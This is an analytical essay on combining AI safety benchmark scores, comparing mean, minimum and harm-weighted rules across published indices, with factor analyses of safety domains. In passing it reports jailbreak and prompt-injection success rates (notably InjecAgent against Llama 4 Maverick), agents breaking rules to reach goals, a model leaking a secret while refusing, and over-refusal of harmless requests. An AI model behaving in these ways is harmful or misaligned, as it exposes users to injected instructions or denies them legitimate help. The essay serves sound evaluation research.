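| Weight on 0.95 | Weight on 0.92 | Weight on 0.88 | Weight on 0.41 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.763 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.545 |

Even at $\rho = 0.5$, which is supposed to give the mean of 0.79, the overall score could be anything from 0.68 to 0.90. Evaluators who adopt this family should publish the weights, not just $\rho$.

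### A rule for ordinary users and attackers together

The middle row of that table is exactly halfway between the mean and the minimum. This looks like an arbitrary compromise, but a similar mix follows from the harm formulas in the last two sections if a model serves two kinds of people. Let $a$ be the share of requests that come from attackers who choose whichever domain does the most harm. Everyone else asks about whatever they need. As before, $p_i$ is domain $i$'s share of ordinary requests, $s_i$ the harm per violation and $v_i$ the violation rate. The average harm per request is then

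$$H = (1-a)\sum_i p_i s_i v_i + a\,\max_i s_i v_i$$

With the invented figures used earlier, ordinary use causes 1,080 units of harm per million requests, and an attacker asking about weapons causes 1 unit per request. Ordinary users and attackers do equal harm when about one request in 930 comes from an attacker. Suppose the developers can cut either privacy violations from 3% to 1% or weapons violations from 2% to 1%.

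| Attackers' share of requests | Harm per million requests now | After work on privacy | After work on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 680 | 1,070 |
| 0.1% | 2,079 | 1,679 | 1,969 |
| 1% | 11,069 | 10,673 | 10,059 |

The privacy project is better until attackers make up about 0.4% of requests, and the weapons project is better above that. Halving the weapons rate reduces the harm from each attack by only 10%, because attackers then switch to the next worst domain, self-harm. Both projects help in every row that includes attackers, so the mixed rule behaves like co-limitation rather than Liebig's law.

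The mixed rule is better justified than an exponent chosen by feel, because each of its numbers describes something in the world. But those numbers are hard to determine. Yu and colleagues' figure of about 1% of real requests containing a known jailbreak is only a loose guide to $a$, since a person who uses a jailbreak may not be seeking the most harmful thing available.

The formula also still adds up separate harms, and the OECD handbook warns that sums miss interactions. In the handbook's example, four air pollutants together damaged plant growth in laboratory experiments far more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, a chatbot that reveals a woman's address and also helps her stalker plan an attack could do more harm than the two failures would do separately.

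### Publishing the scores without a total

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced Stanford's HELM benchmark, instead presents its results as a grid and leaves any total to future work. HELM tests each model on many tasks and measures several qualities, including accuracy, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The paper argues that when two models are compared, one is nearly always better in some cells and worse in others, so calling either model better requires a judgment about which cells matter. A company that wants to run a model on phones, for example, should care more about efficiency than other users do. The researchers therefore doubted that any universal aggregation could suit all preferences, values and circumstances.

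Without a total, the grid ranks two models only if one of them wins in every cell, which rarely happens. If two models are equally likely to win each of 12 domains, and the results are independent, the chance that either model wins all 12 is $2 \times (1/2)^{12}$, or one in 2,048.

Totals that combine over-refusal with under-refusal, which is answering a request the model should have refused, face a more specific objection. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that any single number for both errors assumes a particular share of unsafe requests and a particular severity for each error. For example, a hypothetical cautious model might answer 2% of unsafe requests and refuse 20% of harmless ones, while a hypothetical permissive model might answer 10% of unsafe requests and refuse 4% of harmless ones.

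| Share of requests that are unsafe | Cautious model's errors | Permissive model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 19.8% | 4.1% |

The people who write the test can therefore decide which model wins by choosing the mix of prompts. In the last row, which is probably the closest to ordinary use, the cautious model is better only if answering an unsafe request does about 200 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. That seems likely for weapons but not for mild profanity. Reynolds recommends reporting the two rates separately and adding categories for partial compliance and for refusals that reflect inability.

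Two measures can disagree about the same reply. In Reynolds's small pilot test, a model that had to protect a dummy secret refused to reveal it, but repeated it while explaining the refusal. A single pass or fail for that reply would have to leave out either the correct refusal or the leak.

Separate grades still contain some hidden weights. AILuminate's domain for specialised advice pools medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, so its grade depends on how many of each the test's writers included. Splitting the domain would leave the same problem in the smaller parts, because at some level testers have to treat different replies as equivalent and count them.

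### A pass mark for each domain

People deciding whether to release a model need more than a grid of grades, but they can decide without a total by setting a separate limit for each domain and requiring the model to meet all of them. OpenAI has worked this way since it dropped its overall rating in April 2025. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, combines separate limits with an overall star rating by requiring a minimum score in each test area for a given number of stars.

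The OECD handbook supports such rules for some purposes. It advises against both the arithmetic and the geometric mean when an analyst believes that economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage, because both allow some compensation.

Separate limits amount to a minimum rule with a different pass mark in each domain, and the pass marks can reflect severity. Suppose the developers of the four-domain model will accept at most 0.1 units of harm per request in any domain. Dividing 0.1 by a domain's harm per violation gives the highest acceptable violation rate for that domain.

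| Domain | Harm per violation | Highest acceptable rate | Model's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1 | 10% | 1% | Pass |
| Weapons | 50 | 0.2% | 2% | Fail |
| Privacy | 2 | 5% | 3% | Pass |
| Self-harm | 5 | 2% | 18% | Fail |

The developers learn that they have two domains to fix and how far each has to improve.

Strict limits take many prompts to check, though. A model whose true violation rate on weapons is 0.2% has a 13.5% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a violation. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%, testers need about 1,500 prompts with no violations, which is more than AILuminate's 1,000 per domain. A fixed limit of 0.2% also passes a model with a rate of 0.19% and fails one with a rate of 0.21%, even though the two are nearly the same. And it cannot help a buyer choose between two models that both pass, so comparing the average scores of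 the models that meet every limit is a sensible second step.

### Readers who add up the scores anyway

People who object to withholding a total usually argue that readers will make one themselves. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who value a single figure because it attracts journalists and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who consider the weights arbitrary. It quotes a judgment that the temptation to sum up a complicated subject in one figure is "irresistible". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* concedes much of this, acknowledging that a large grid may overload readers and comparing single scores to GDP and calorie counts, which are crude but useful.

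Readers who choose their own rule may also choose a bad one, such as counting first places. The OECD handbook gives an example in which 21 indicators rank four countries.

| Number of indicators | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

A newspaper could defend naming country A, B or C the winner, depending on how it combines the indicators. A has the most first places, eight, but ranks last on the other 13 indicators. If each country gets three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, B wins with 44 points. If the countries are compared in pairs, and the one that ranks higher on more indicators wins each pair, C beats all the others.

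The handbook connects such results with Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and concludes that no perfect aggregation rule exists. That conclusion is slightly too strong for safety scores, because the theorem applies when only rankings are available, and violation rates also show how far apart two models are. A total based on rates and severity is therefore possible in principle.

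A publisher who withholds a total doesn't stop others from circulating one, and loses the chance to choose its weights. It is better to put the domain results and any failed limits first, then give a total with its formula and weights printed next to it. UNDP went further in 2010 by offering, alongside its official index, an online tool that let readers choose their own indicators and weights for human development.

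## What changes when published scores are aggregated differently

Anyone can re-rank a published table of domain scores by each model's lowest score instead of its mean. In most of the safety tables below, the two rankings have roughly the same models at the top and bottom. They tend to differ in how they order models with similar averages, and the mean makes weak results look much less severe than the minimum does.

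### The Systemic Risk Index and its worst case

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index is a public dashboard with safety scores for 18 models from nine companies. To build it, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*) sorted 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks under the four main risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These risks are help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to shift the beliefs or behaviour of whole populations or important decision-makers.

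Models may have seen the published items in training, so the original wording doesn't count towards the score. Instead, the researchers vary each item in ways that should leave the harm unchanged. They paraphrase it, switch between formal and casual language, change the framing, or ask the model to reconsider its first answer. They also put the request into a realistic work scenario with invented documents and instructions.

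The dashboard offers two views. The average view averages a model's results across all versions of an item, and the worst-case view counts only the lowest result. All 18 models score lower in the worst-case view, by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

This worst-case score takes the lowest score among versions of the same item, then averages over items and domains as usual. Unlike a minimum rule for domains, it lets a good result on weapons make up for a bad one on manipulation. How far it falls below the average score depends on how a model's failures are distributed across items. Suppose two models each answer five versions of five requests and fail on 5 of the 25, so both average 80%. The model that fails on every version of a single request has a worst-case score of 80%, while the one that fails on one version of each request scores zero.

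Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B is a real example of scattered failures. Its average of 72.4 is almost the same as those of Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash, but in the worst-case view it scores 35.8, while Gemma scores 50.3 and Qwen 49.3. Such large differences are unusual, and only five of the 153 pairs of models change order between the two views.

### Ranking the companies by their lowest domain

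Emmerson and colleagues also publish scores for each company, which are enough to calculate the domain minimum. The scores below come from the worst-case view. The dashboard's slider for lowering the scores of more capable models does not seem to have affected these figures. Each overall score is the plain mean of the four domain scores and is within about a point of the average worst-case score of that company's models.

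| Company | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 | 48.1 |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
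| Meta | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 | 9.4 |

Under the minimum rule, Z.ai overtakes xAI and Alibaba overtakes Google. The other five companies keep their places, including Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones.

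A company's shortfall is the distance between its mean and its lowest score. A company that leads another on the mean falls behind it on the minimum only if its shortfall is larger by more than its lead, which is true only of these pairs. xAI leads Z.ai by only 0.3 points on the mean, but its shortfall is 18.2 points and Z.ai's is 11.2, so Z.ai moves ahead on the minimum. OpenAI leads xAI by almost 8 points and has a smaller shortfall, so it stays ahead under both rules.

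The reversal between xAI and Z.ai is more convincing than the one between Google and Alibaba. xAI and Z.ai are effectively tied on the mean but almost 7 points apart on the minimum. Google and Alibaba are 2.6 points apart on the mean and 1.7 points apart in the opposite direction on the minimum. A buyer would be wrong to treat either gap between Google and Alibaba as a clear difference in safety.

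Manipulation is the lowest domain for seven of the nine companies. The exceptions are DeepSeek, which is weakest on cyberattacks, and Mistral, which is weakest on CBRN weapons. The minimum rule therefore ranks most companies by their manipulation scores, which have the weakest evidence behind them. A human checker compared samples of the reworded items with the originals and found that the harm was still the same in 67% of the manipulation samples, compared with 79% to 96% in the other domains. The two AI judges also agreed less with human graders on manipulation than on any other domain.

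Low scores in the manipulation domain may not mean the same thing as low scores in the others. The manipulation tests include questionnaires about political leaders and authoritarian values, on which no company reached 50. But on a test of direct requests for harmful political and social content, OpenAI scored 95.4 and Anthropic 91.7. Without the manipulation domain, Z.ai's lowest domain score is still higher than xAI's (61.1 to 60.2), but Google moves back ahead of Alibaba.

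### How finely to divide the table

Each domain score in the index is itself an average, so it can also hide a weak result. Google's CBRN score of 60.9 combines 97.2 on HarmBench, the highest of any company, with 24.6 on SOSBench. The HarmBench items used here are direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, while the SOSBench prompts request help specific enough to be useful in practice. Someone who objects to averaging domain scores because it hides weaknesses has no obvious reason to accept averaging within a domain.

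Taking the minimum over the 17 individual tests that count towards the grades changes the ranking much more.

| Company | Place by mean | Place by lowest domain | Lowest single test | Place by lowest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 42.0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 32.5 | 2 |
| xAI | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai | 4 | 3 | 22.2 | 3 |
| Google | 5 | 6 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 | 0.9 | 7 |
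| Meta | 7 | 7 | 10.4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0.0 | 9 |

xAI falls to eighth place, below Meta and DeepSeek, whose overall scores are little more than half of xAI's. The cause is a single test that presents human-rights scenarios to a model twice. The first time, the instructions tell the model to defend individual liberty, and the second time they tell it to defend the authority of the state. A wide gap between the two sets of answers counts as a failure. xAI, Alibaba and Google all score below 2, but a model could do that simply by following its instructions closely. Whether this is manipulation or ordinary obedience is debatable, and it seems a poor reason to rank xAI below DeepSeek, which does far worse on weapons and cyberattacks.

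The domain-level reversals remain even without this test. Z.ai would still lead xAI on manipulation, by about 50 to 46, and Alibaba would still lead Google, by about 43 to 41. A domain minimum is a reasonable compromise because one odd test among eleven can't determine the manipulation score by itself.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then fill in a questionnaire. Seventeen agreed that they could tell whether it was showing an average or a worst case. Fourteen agreed that they understood how this choice could change the interpretation of a company's rank, and only ten agreed that they understood what the score does not represent. Nobody tested whether they had understood these things correctly.

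### Two top fives with no model in common

Gilda and Gilda used results from Stanford's HELM project to rank 54 models twice, first by their mean score on ten tasks and then by their lowest score. The rank correlation was high, at 0.89, but one model moved 21 places and no model was in the top five of both lists.

These results are compatible because a rank correlation describes the whole list. With 54 models, a correlation of 0.89 means that a model typically moves about seven places. That hardly matters for telling whether a model is in the upper or lower half, but it is enough to replace every model in a top five.

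Gilda and Gilda also re-ranked a smaller HELM table with 22 models and five tests. The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.87, but four of the top five models stayed the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth place to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

Neither table measures safety. The larger one comes from a benchmark that Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) describes as a lightweight test of broad capabilities. Its tasks cover areas such as mathematics, law, medicine and translation, and being bad at translating German, for example, doesn't make a model dangerous.

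A more technical objection is that HELM Lite scores translation with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. A good translation can use different words, so BLEU scores are usually far below 1. Gilda and Gilda name translation, at 0.26, as a weakest link in this table, while the top models scored 0.96 on school mathematics and 0.97 on a science quiz. When a model's lowest score is its BLEU score, the minimum rule ranks it on translation alone, even if it translates well. Gilda and Gilda argue that the minimum rewards models that don't collapse on the hardest tests, but a BLEU score of 0.26 is not a collapse. The lack of overlap between the top fives may therefore reflect the choice of scale more than hidden weaknesses.

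### HELM's safety scores

HELM also has a safety benchmark, which is a fairer test because all its scores run from 0 to 1 and good models come close to 1 on every part. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) describes the five tests it combines. HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, BBQ asks multiple-choice questions about social bias, and XSTest includes harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. The fourth test contains plainly unsafe requests, and the fifth contains attacks by human testers.

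In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) table of November 2025 results for six models, the mean and the minimum give the same order, except that the minimum separates two models with equal means. But the means run from 0.84 to 0.98 and the minimums from 0.40 to 0.97. xAI's Grok-4 has the lowest mean, 0.84, which doesn't sound alarming, but it scored 0.40 on HarmBench and at least 0.92 on everything else. The mean is therefore good enough for finding the safest of these models, but it could badly mislead someone deciding whether Grok-4 is safe enough.

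In the same edition's results on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests in four areas of risk, the middle of the ranking changes more when models are ranked by their minimum instead of their mean. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a mean of 0.79 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 0.74 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's lowest score is higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.61. Grok-4 has the lowest mean by a wide margin, at 0.40, but ranks two places higher on the minimum. The bottom three minimums are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, so the order among those models means little.

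Anyone who takes minimums automatically risks basing the result on a faulty score. In a later table, from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.00 on BBQ. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would score higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96. The most likely explanation is a fault in the test, such as answers in a format that the scoring software couldn't read.

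The published average for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.87, which matches the mean of its four nonzero scores. Including its zero on the fifth test would lower the average to 0.70. Under the minimum rule, the model ranks last of eight if the zero counts and fourth if it doesn't. A tester has to decide what to do about a broken result under either rule, but under the minimum rule the entire grade depends on that decision.

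### Twenty models in ten domains

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) is closer to the kind of benchmark that most needs an aggregation rule, because it has ten separate safety domains and a written policy for each. Its overall scores range from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. On average, the models gave safe replies to 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation but only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. None of the 20 models replied safely to even half of the privacy prompts.

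Re-ranking these models by their lowest domain moves one of them a long way.

| Model | Overall score | Place | Lowest domain score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 2 | 31.8% | joint 4 |
| Nova Premier | 85.6% | 3 | 31.8% | joint 4 |
| GPT 4.1 | 85.5% | 4 | 31.8% | joint 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 8 | 40.9% | joint 2 |
| Grok 3 | 68.7% | 13 | 40.9% | joint 2 |

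Grok 3 rises from thirteenth place to joint second, above Claude Sonnet 4, although its overall score is 17 points lower. Contreras began with 25 prompts per domain and removed those the automated judge scored inconsistently, leaving 22 for privacy. A score of 40.9% is 9 safe replies out of 22, and 31.8% is 7 out of 22. Two replies therefore account for Grok 3's lead over five of the six models with the best overall scores, a difference that chance could easily produce in a test of this size.

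The low privacy scores are too widespread to be due to chance, but they may partly reflect a strict policy that forbids models to make up personal details about real people or write anything falsely attributed to them. Contreras suggests that developers may see imitation of public figures as creative or satirical, and so put fewer safeguards on it. If so, developers were content for their models to give some of the replies marked unsafe. Under the minimum rule, the strictest policy in a benchmark largely determines every model's grade.

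Contreras works for Aymara, a startup that sells safety testing, and the paper introduces its product. Aymara therefore has an interest in finding that leading models have serious weaknesses that only detailed testing reveals. The same proprietary AI model wrote the prompts and judged the replies, though a human reviewer who didn't know its verdicts agreed with 93% of them in a sample of 226 replies. Aymara has not released the full set of prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

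Contreras tested the models in May and June 2025, and most of the companies have since released newer ones, so the scores are no guide to how today's models handle privacy. They still show that 20 models from ten companies could share a weakness that didn't appear in their overall scores.

### What the averages hid

The tables contain several kinds of weak result, and the minimum rule exposes some better than others. In some cases the models share a weak domain, such as privacy in Contreras's study or manipulation in the Systemic Risk Index. In the 2025 AIR-Bench results, seven of the eight models did worst on system and operational risks, such as help with hacking. A low minimum in these cases is useful to a regulator or developer because it reveals a problem that switching models would not solve. It is less useful to a buyer because it compares the models on one domain and ignores the other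 results.

A gap in a single model matters more to a buyer, who can avoid it by choosing another model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 models on four benchmarks and finds such a gap in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. On InjecAgent, attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads while doing a routine task. The attacks succeeded 42% of the time against Maverick and about 2% against the next most vulnerable model. Yet Maverick had one of the lowest rates of misbehaviour on another benchmark, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a goal.

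The minimum rule would not have revealed this gap. Maverick's unsafe rate on a third benchmark, AgentDojo, was 92%, so its lowest score would have been on that benchmark, even though 92% was about average for the 12 models. Seeing the gap requires comparing Maverick with other models on each benchmark separately. The Systemic Risk Index also includes InjecAgent, where Meta scores 31.5 and no other company scores below 63. But Emmerson and colleagues treat that test as a diagnostic and leave it out of the grades, so neither the mean nor the minimum of the published domain scores reflects it.

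A model whose safety score changes when prompts are reworded has a different kind of weakness, because it can affect every domain at once. Llama 3.1 8B's score dropped 37 points in the worst-case view because of differences between versions of the same request. A minimum over domains could miss this if the testers used only one version of each prompt. They can find it directly by repeating the test with new wordings.

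The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI judge scored the same replies from six models under 12 versions of its instructions. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their ranks, but some models in the middle changed places. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between two versions.

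Individual domains were much less stable. For copyright, the share of replies that the judge considered harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between versions of the instructions. If copyright were one of four equally weighted domains, that swing would move the mean by about 10 points. Under the minimum rule, it could move the overall score by the full 39.6 points.

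## Do a model's safety domains rise and fall together?

In most published safety tables, ranking models by their mean score or by their lowest domain score puts roughly the same models at the top and bottom. This would happen if models differed mainly in one underlying trait that affected every domain, such as a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Statisticians call such a trait a latent factor, which they can't observe directly but infer from scores that rise and fall together. Tests of whether models refuse various kinds of harmful request give fairly good evidence for a single factor. Adding tests of truthfulness, over-refusal and the behaviour of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, gives evidence against one.

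### What a single factor would mean for the mean and the minimum

Suppose a model's score in every domain depends only on one trait and always rises with it. Of any two models, the one with more of the trait then scores higher in every domain, so it has both the higher mean and the higher minimum. Ranking models by their mean therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their minimum.

| Model | Hate | Privacy | Weapons | Mean | Minimum |
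|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

A buyer picking one of the three models can use either rule, but someone deciding whether B is safe enough to release has to choose between them, because B's violation rate is 9% on average and 20% on weapons.

Real domains never correlate perfectly. If the scores in two domains follow a two-variable bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the chance that the domains put two randomly chosen models in opposite orders is

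$$P(\text{opposite orders}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

Even when scores in two safety domains have a correlation of 0.75, they rank 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. The share is 14% at a correlation of 0.9, 50% at zero and 75% at −0.7.

### How researchers look for a factor

Factor analysis looks for a small number of factors that would reproduce the correlations between every pair of tests. A common first check uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much of the variation among models lies along each independent direction. If all $k$ tests have the same positive correlation $r$, the largest eigenvalue is $1 + (k-1)r$ and the others are all $1 - r$. For eight tests with a correlation of 0.5, the largest is 4.5 and the other seven are 0.5, so the main direction accounts for 4.5/8, or 56%, of the variation. If the tests are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1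 and no direction stands out.

The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second grows with the number of tests, so a large ratio does not require high correlations. With 18 equally correlated tests, a correlation of 0.26 is enough for a ratio of 7.4.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, works with single questions instead of total scores. Applied to safety, it treats the model as a student, each prompt as a question and a safe reply as the right answer:

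$$P(\text{safe reply}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's level of the trait, $b$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $a$ measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. With $a = 2$, a model at $\theta = 0$ has an 88% chance of replying safely to an easy prompt ($b = -1$) and a 12% chance of replying safely to a hard one ($b = 1$). So a model can have a very low score in one domain just because the prompts there are harder. There is evidence for a second trait only if the ranking of the models changes from one group of prompts to another by more than chance would explain.

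### Eighteen kinds of harm in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for a single factor in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They used MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in ten languages and covers 18 categories of harm, and collected ten replies to each prompt from 16 models. They ran most of the models at several settings of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. The first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. This fits an earlier finding by Arditi and others that a single direction in models' internal activity controls refusal.

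The result was weaker on a second set of prompts, XSafety, where the ratio was 3.3. Zhang and colleagues call that borderline. The 61 configurations are also less informative than 61 different models would be, since configurations of the same model behave alike.

A more basic limitation is that refusal gets the top score on every MultiJail prompt, even the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model rate the wording of the prompts, and it rated 45 of the 315 as benign or fairly open to a benign reading. One of these is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. The shared factor could therefore be partly a general caution that has little to do with recognising harm.

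Although one factor dominated, safety differed between categories. Averaged over all configurations, the share of safe replies ranged from 86.5% for child abuse to 97.8% for requests for personal information, with a mean of 91%. The violation rate for child abuse was about one and a half times the average.

The models also did not share a weakest category. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently the same categories were hardest across configurations and got 0.46, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Requests for personal information were almost always the easiest category. Fraud and animal abuse were among the hardest for some configurations and among the easiest for others. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because many categories had similar rates, but a developer could not safely assume that its weakest category is the same as another company's.

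The weakest language varied too. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research on languages with little training data suggests. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 from xAI, whose Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. A few extreme results for single prompts probably came from bad translations, such as one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

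### Eight benchmarks and three factors

MultiJail measures one behaviour across many topics. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared several behaviours. They collected replies from 192 models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's level of the trait each benchmark measures. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%.

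| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm |
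| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | Contextual harm |

How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to how truthful its other answers were, with a correlation of 0.01. One refusal benchmark, AHB, was negatively correlated with TruthfulQA (−0.56).

The factor names may not accurately describe what the factors measure. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm factor, are also the only two that score replies by searching for set phrases, so that factor may reflect the scoring method as much as any trait of the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the names are only summaries. They are confident that there are at least two factors, but not that there are exactly three. Both of their methods clearly rejected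 a single factor.

### The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add refusal and over-refusal scores together. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other but correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal.

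In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same inverse relationship in another set of benchmarks. They treat refusal and over-refusal as separate concepts, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put them at opposite ends of one factor. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because in the version of item response theory that Desai and colleagues used, more of a trait can only raise scores, so two traits are needed to describe two tests that move in opposite directions.

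If a single factor drives the scores, the mean and the minimum are guaranteed to agree only when that factor moves every score in the same direction. For example, three hypothetical models might differ only in strictness.

| Model | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Balanced | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
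| Strict | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The means are nearly equal because a gain on one side cancels a loss on the other. The balanced model has a clearly higher minimum, which supports the minimum rule as long as the table includes over-refusal. If the testers leave out the harmless requests, both rules rank the strict model first.

The trade-off is only partial. A correlation between −0.67 and −0.77 means that strictness on harmful requests accounts for 45% to 59% of the variance in over-refusal. A model can therefore do well on both, presumably by being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

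### Benchmarks with the same label

If safety domains were real traits, two benchmarks for the same domain should at least rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them meant to measure some aspect of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

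Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually agreed, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations between pairs of benchmarks were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may cover several different things.

The way a benchmark scores replies seemed to matter more to how it ranked models than its subject did. Benchmarks that used an AI judge to grade free-form answers tended to rank models alike, even when they tested different concepts. The rankings from one multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the refusal benchmarks with an AI judge. Once Desai and colleagues accounted for whether a benchmark used an AI judge, a shared concept no longer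 predicted closer agreement between benchmarks.

They also found that one bias score is probably mislabelled. The accuracy score of BBQ, the social bias test in HELM Safety, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the correct choice is that nobody can tell. Either prejudice or poor reasoning will make a model get these wrong. A low BBQ score could therefore lead developers to work on prejudice when the model's problem is reading comprehension.

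All of this weakens the case for both the mean and the minimum. The mean combines scores that have little in common. The minimum is meant to identify the model's weakest domain, but that domain's score may be lowest because of the question format.

### One benchmark examined closely

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examines whether HarmBench, which is also part of HELM Safety, measures a single trait when taken alone. The study was meant to cover four HELM Safety datasets that test refusal, but models replied safely to between 92% and 94% of the prompts in the other three, which left too little variation to analyse. They replied safely to 67% of the HarmBench prompts.

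This probably explains some of the agreement between the mean and the minimum on HELM Safety. If nearly every model passes the other tests, differences in the mean come mostly from HarmBench, which is also the lowest score for many models. Both rules then rank models mostly by HarmBench, whether or not a single trait affects performance on all the safety tests.

Stewart and colleagues took results for 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench prompts, hid a fifth of them at a time, and tried to predict the hidden results from the rest. Their best statistical model with one trait gave the true outcomes a typical probability of 72%, and one with three traits raised this to 77%. The three traits covered direct requests for harmful help, requests with a longer background text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Using a separate trait for each of HarmBench's seven harm domains predicted the results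 hardly any better than using these three.

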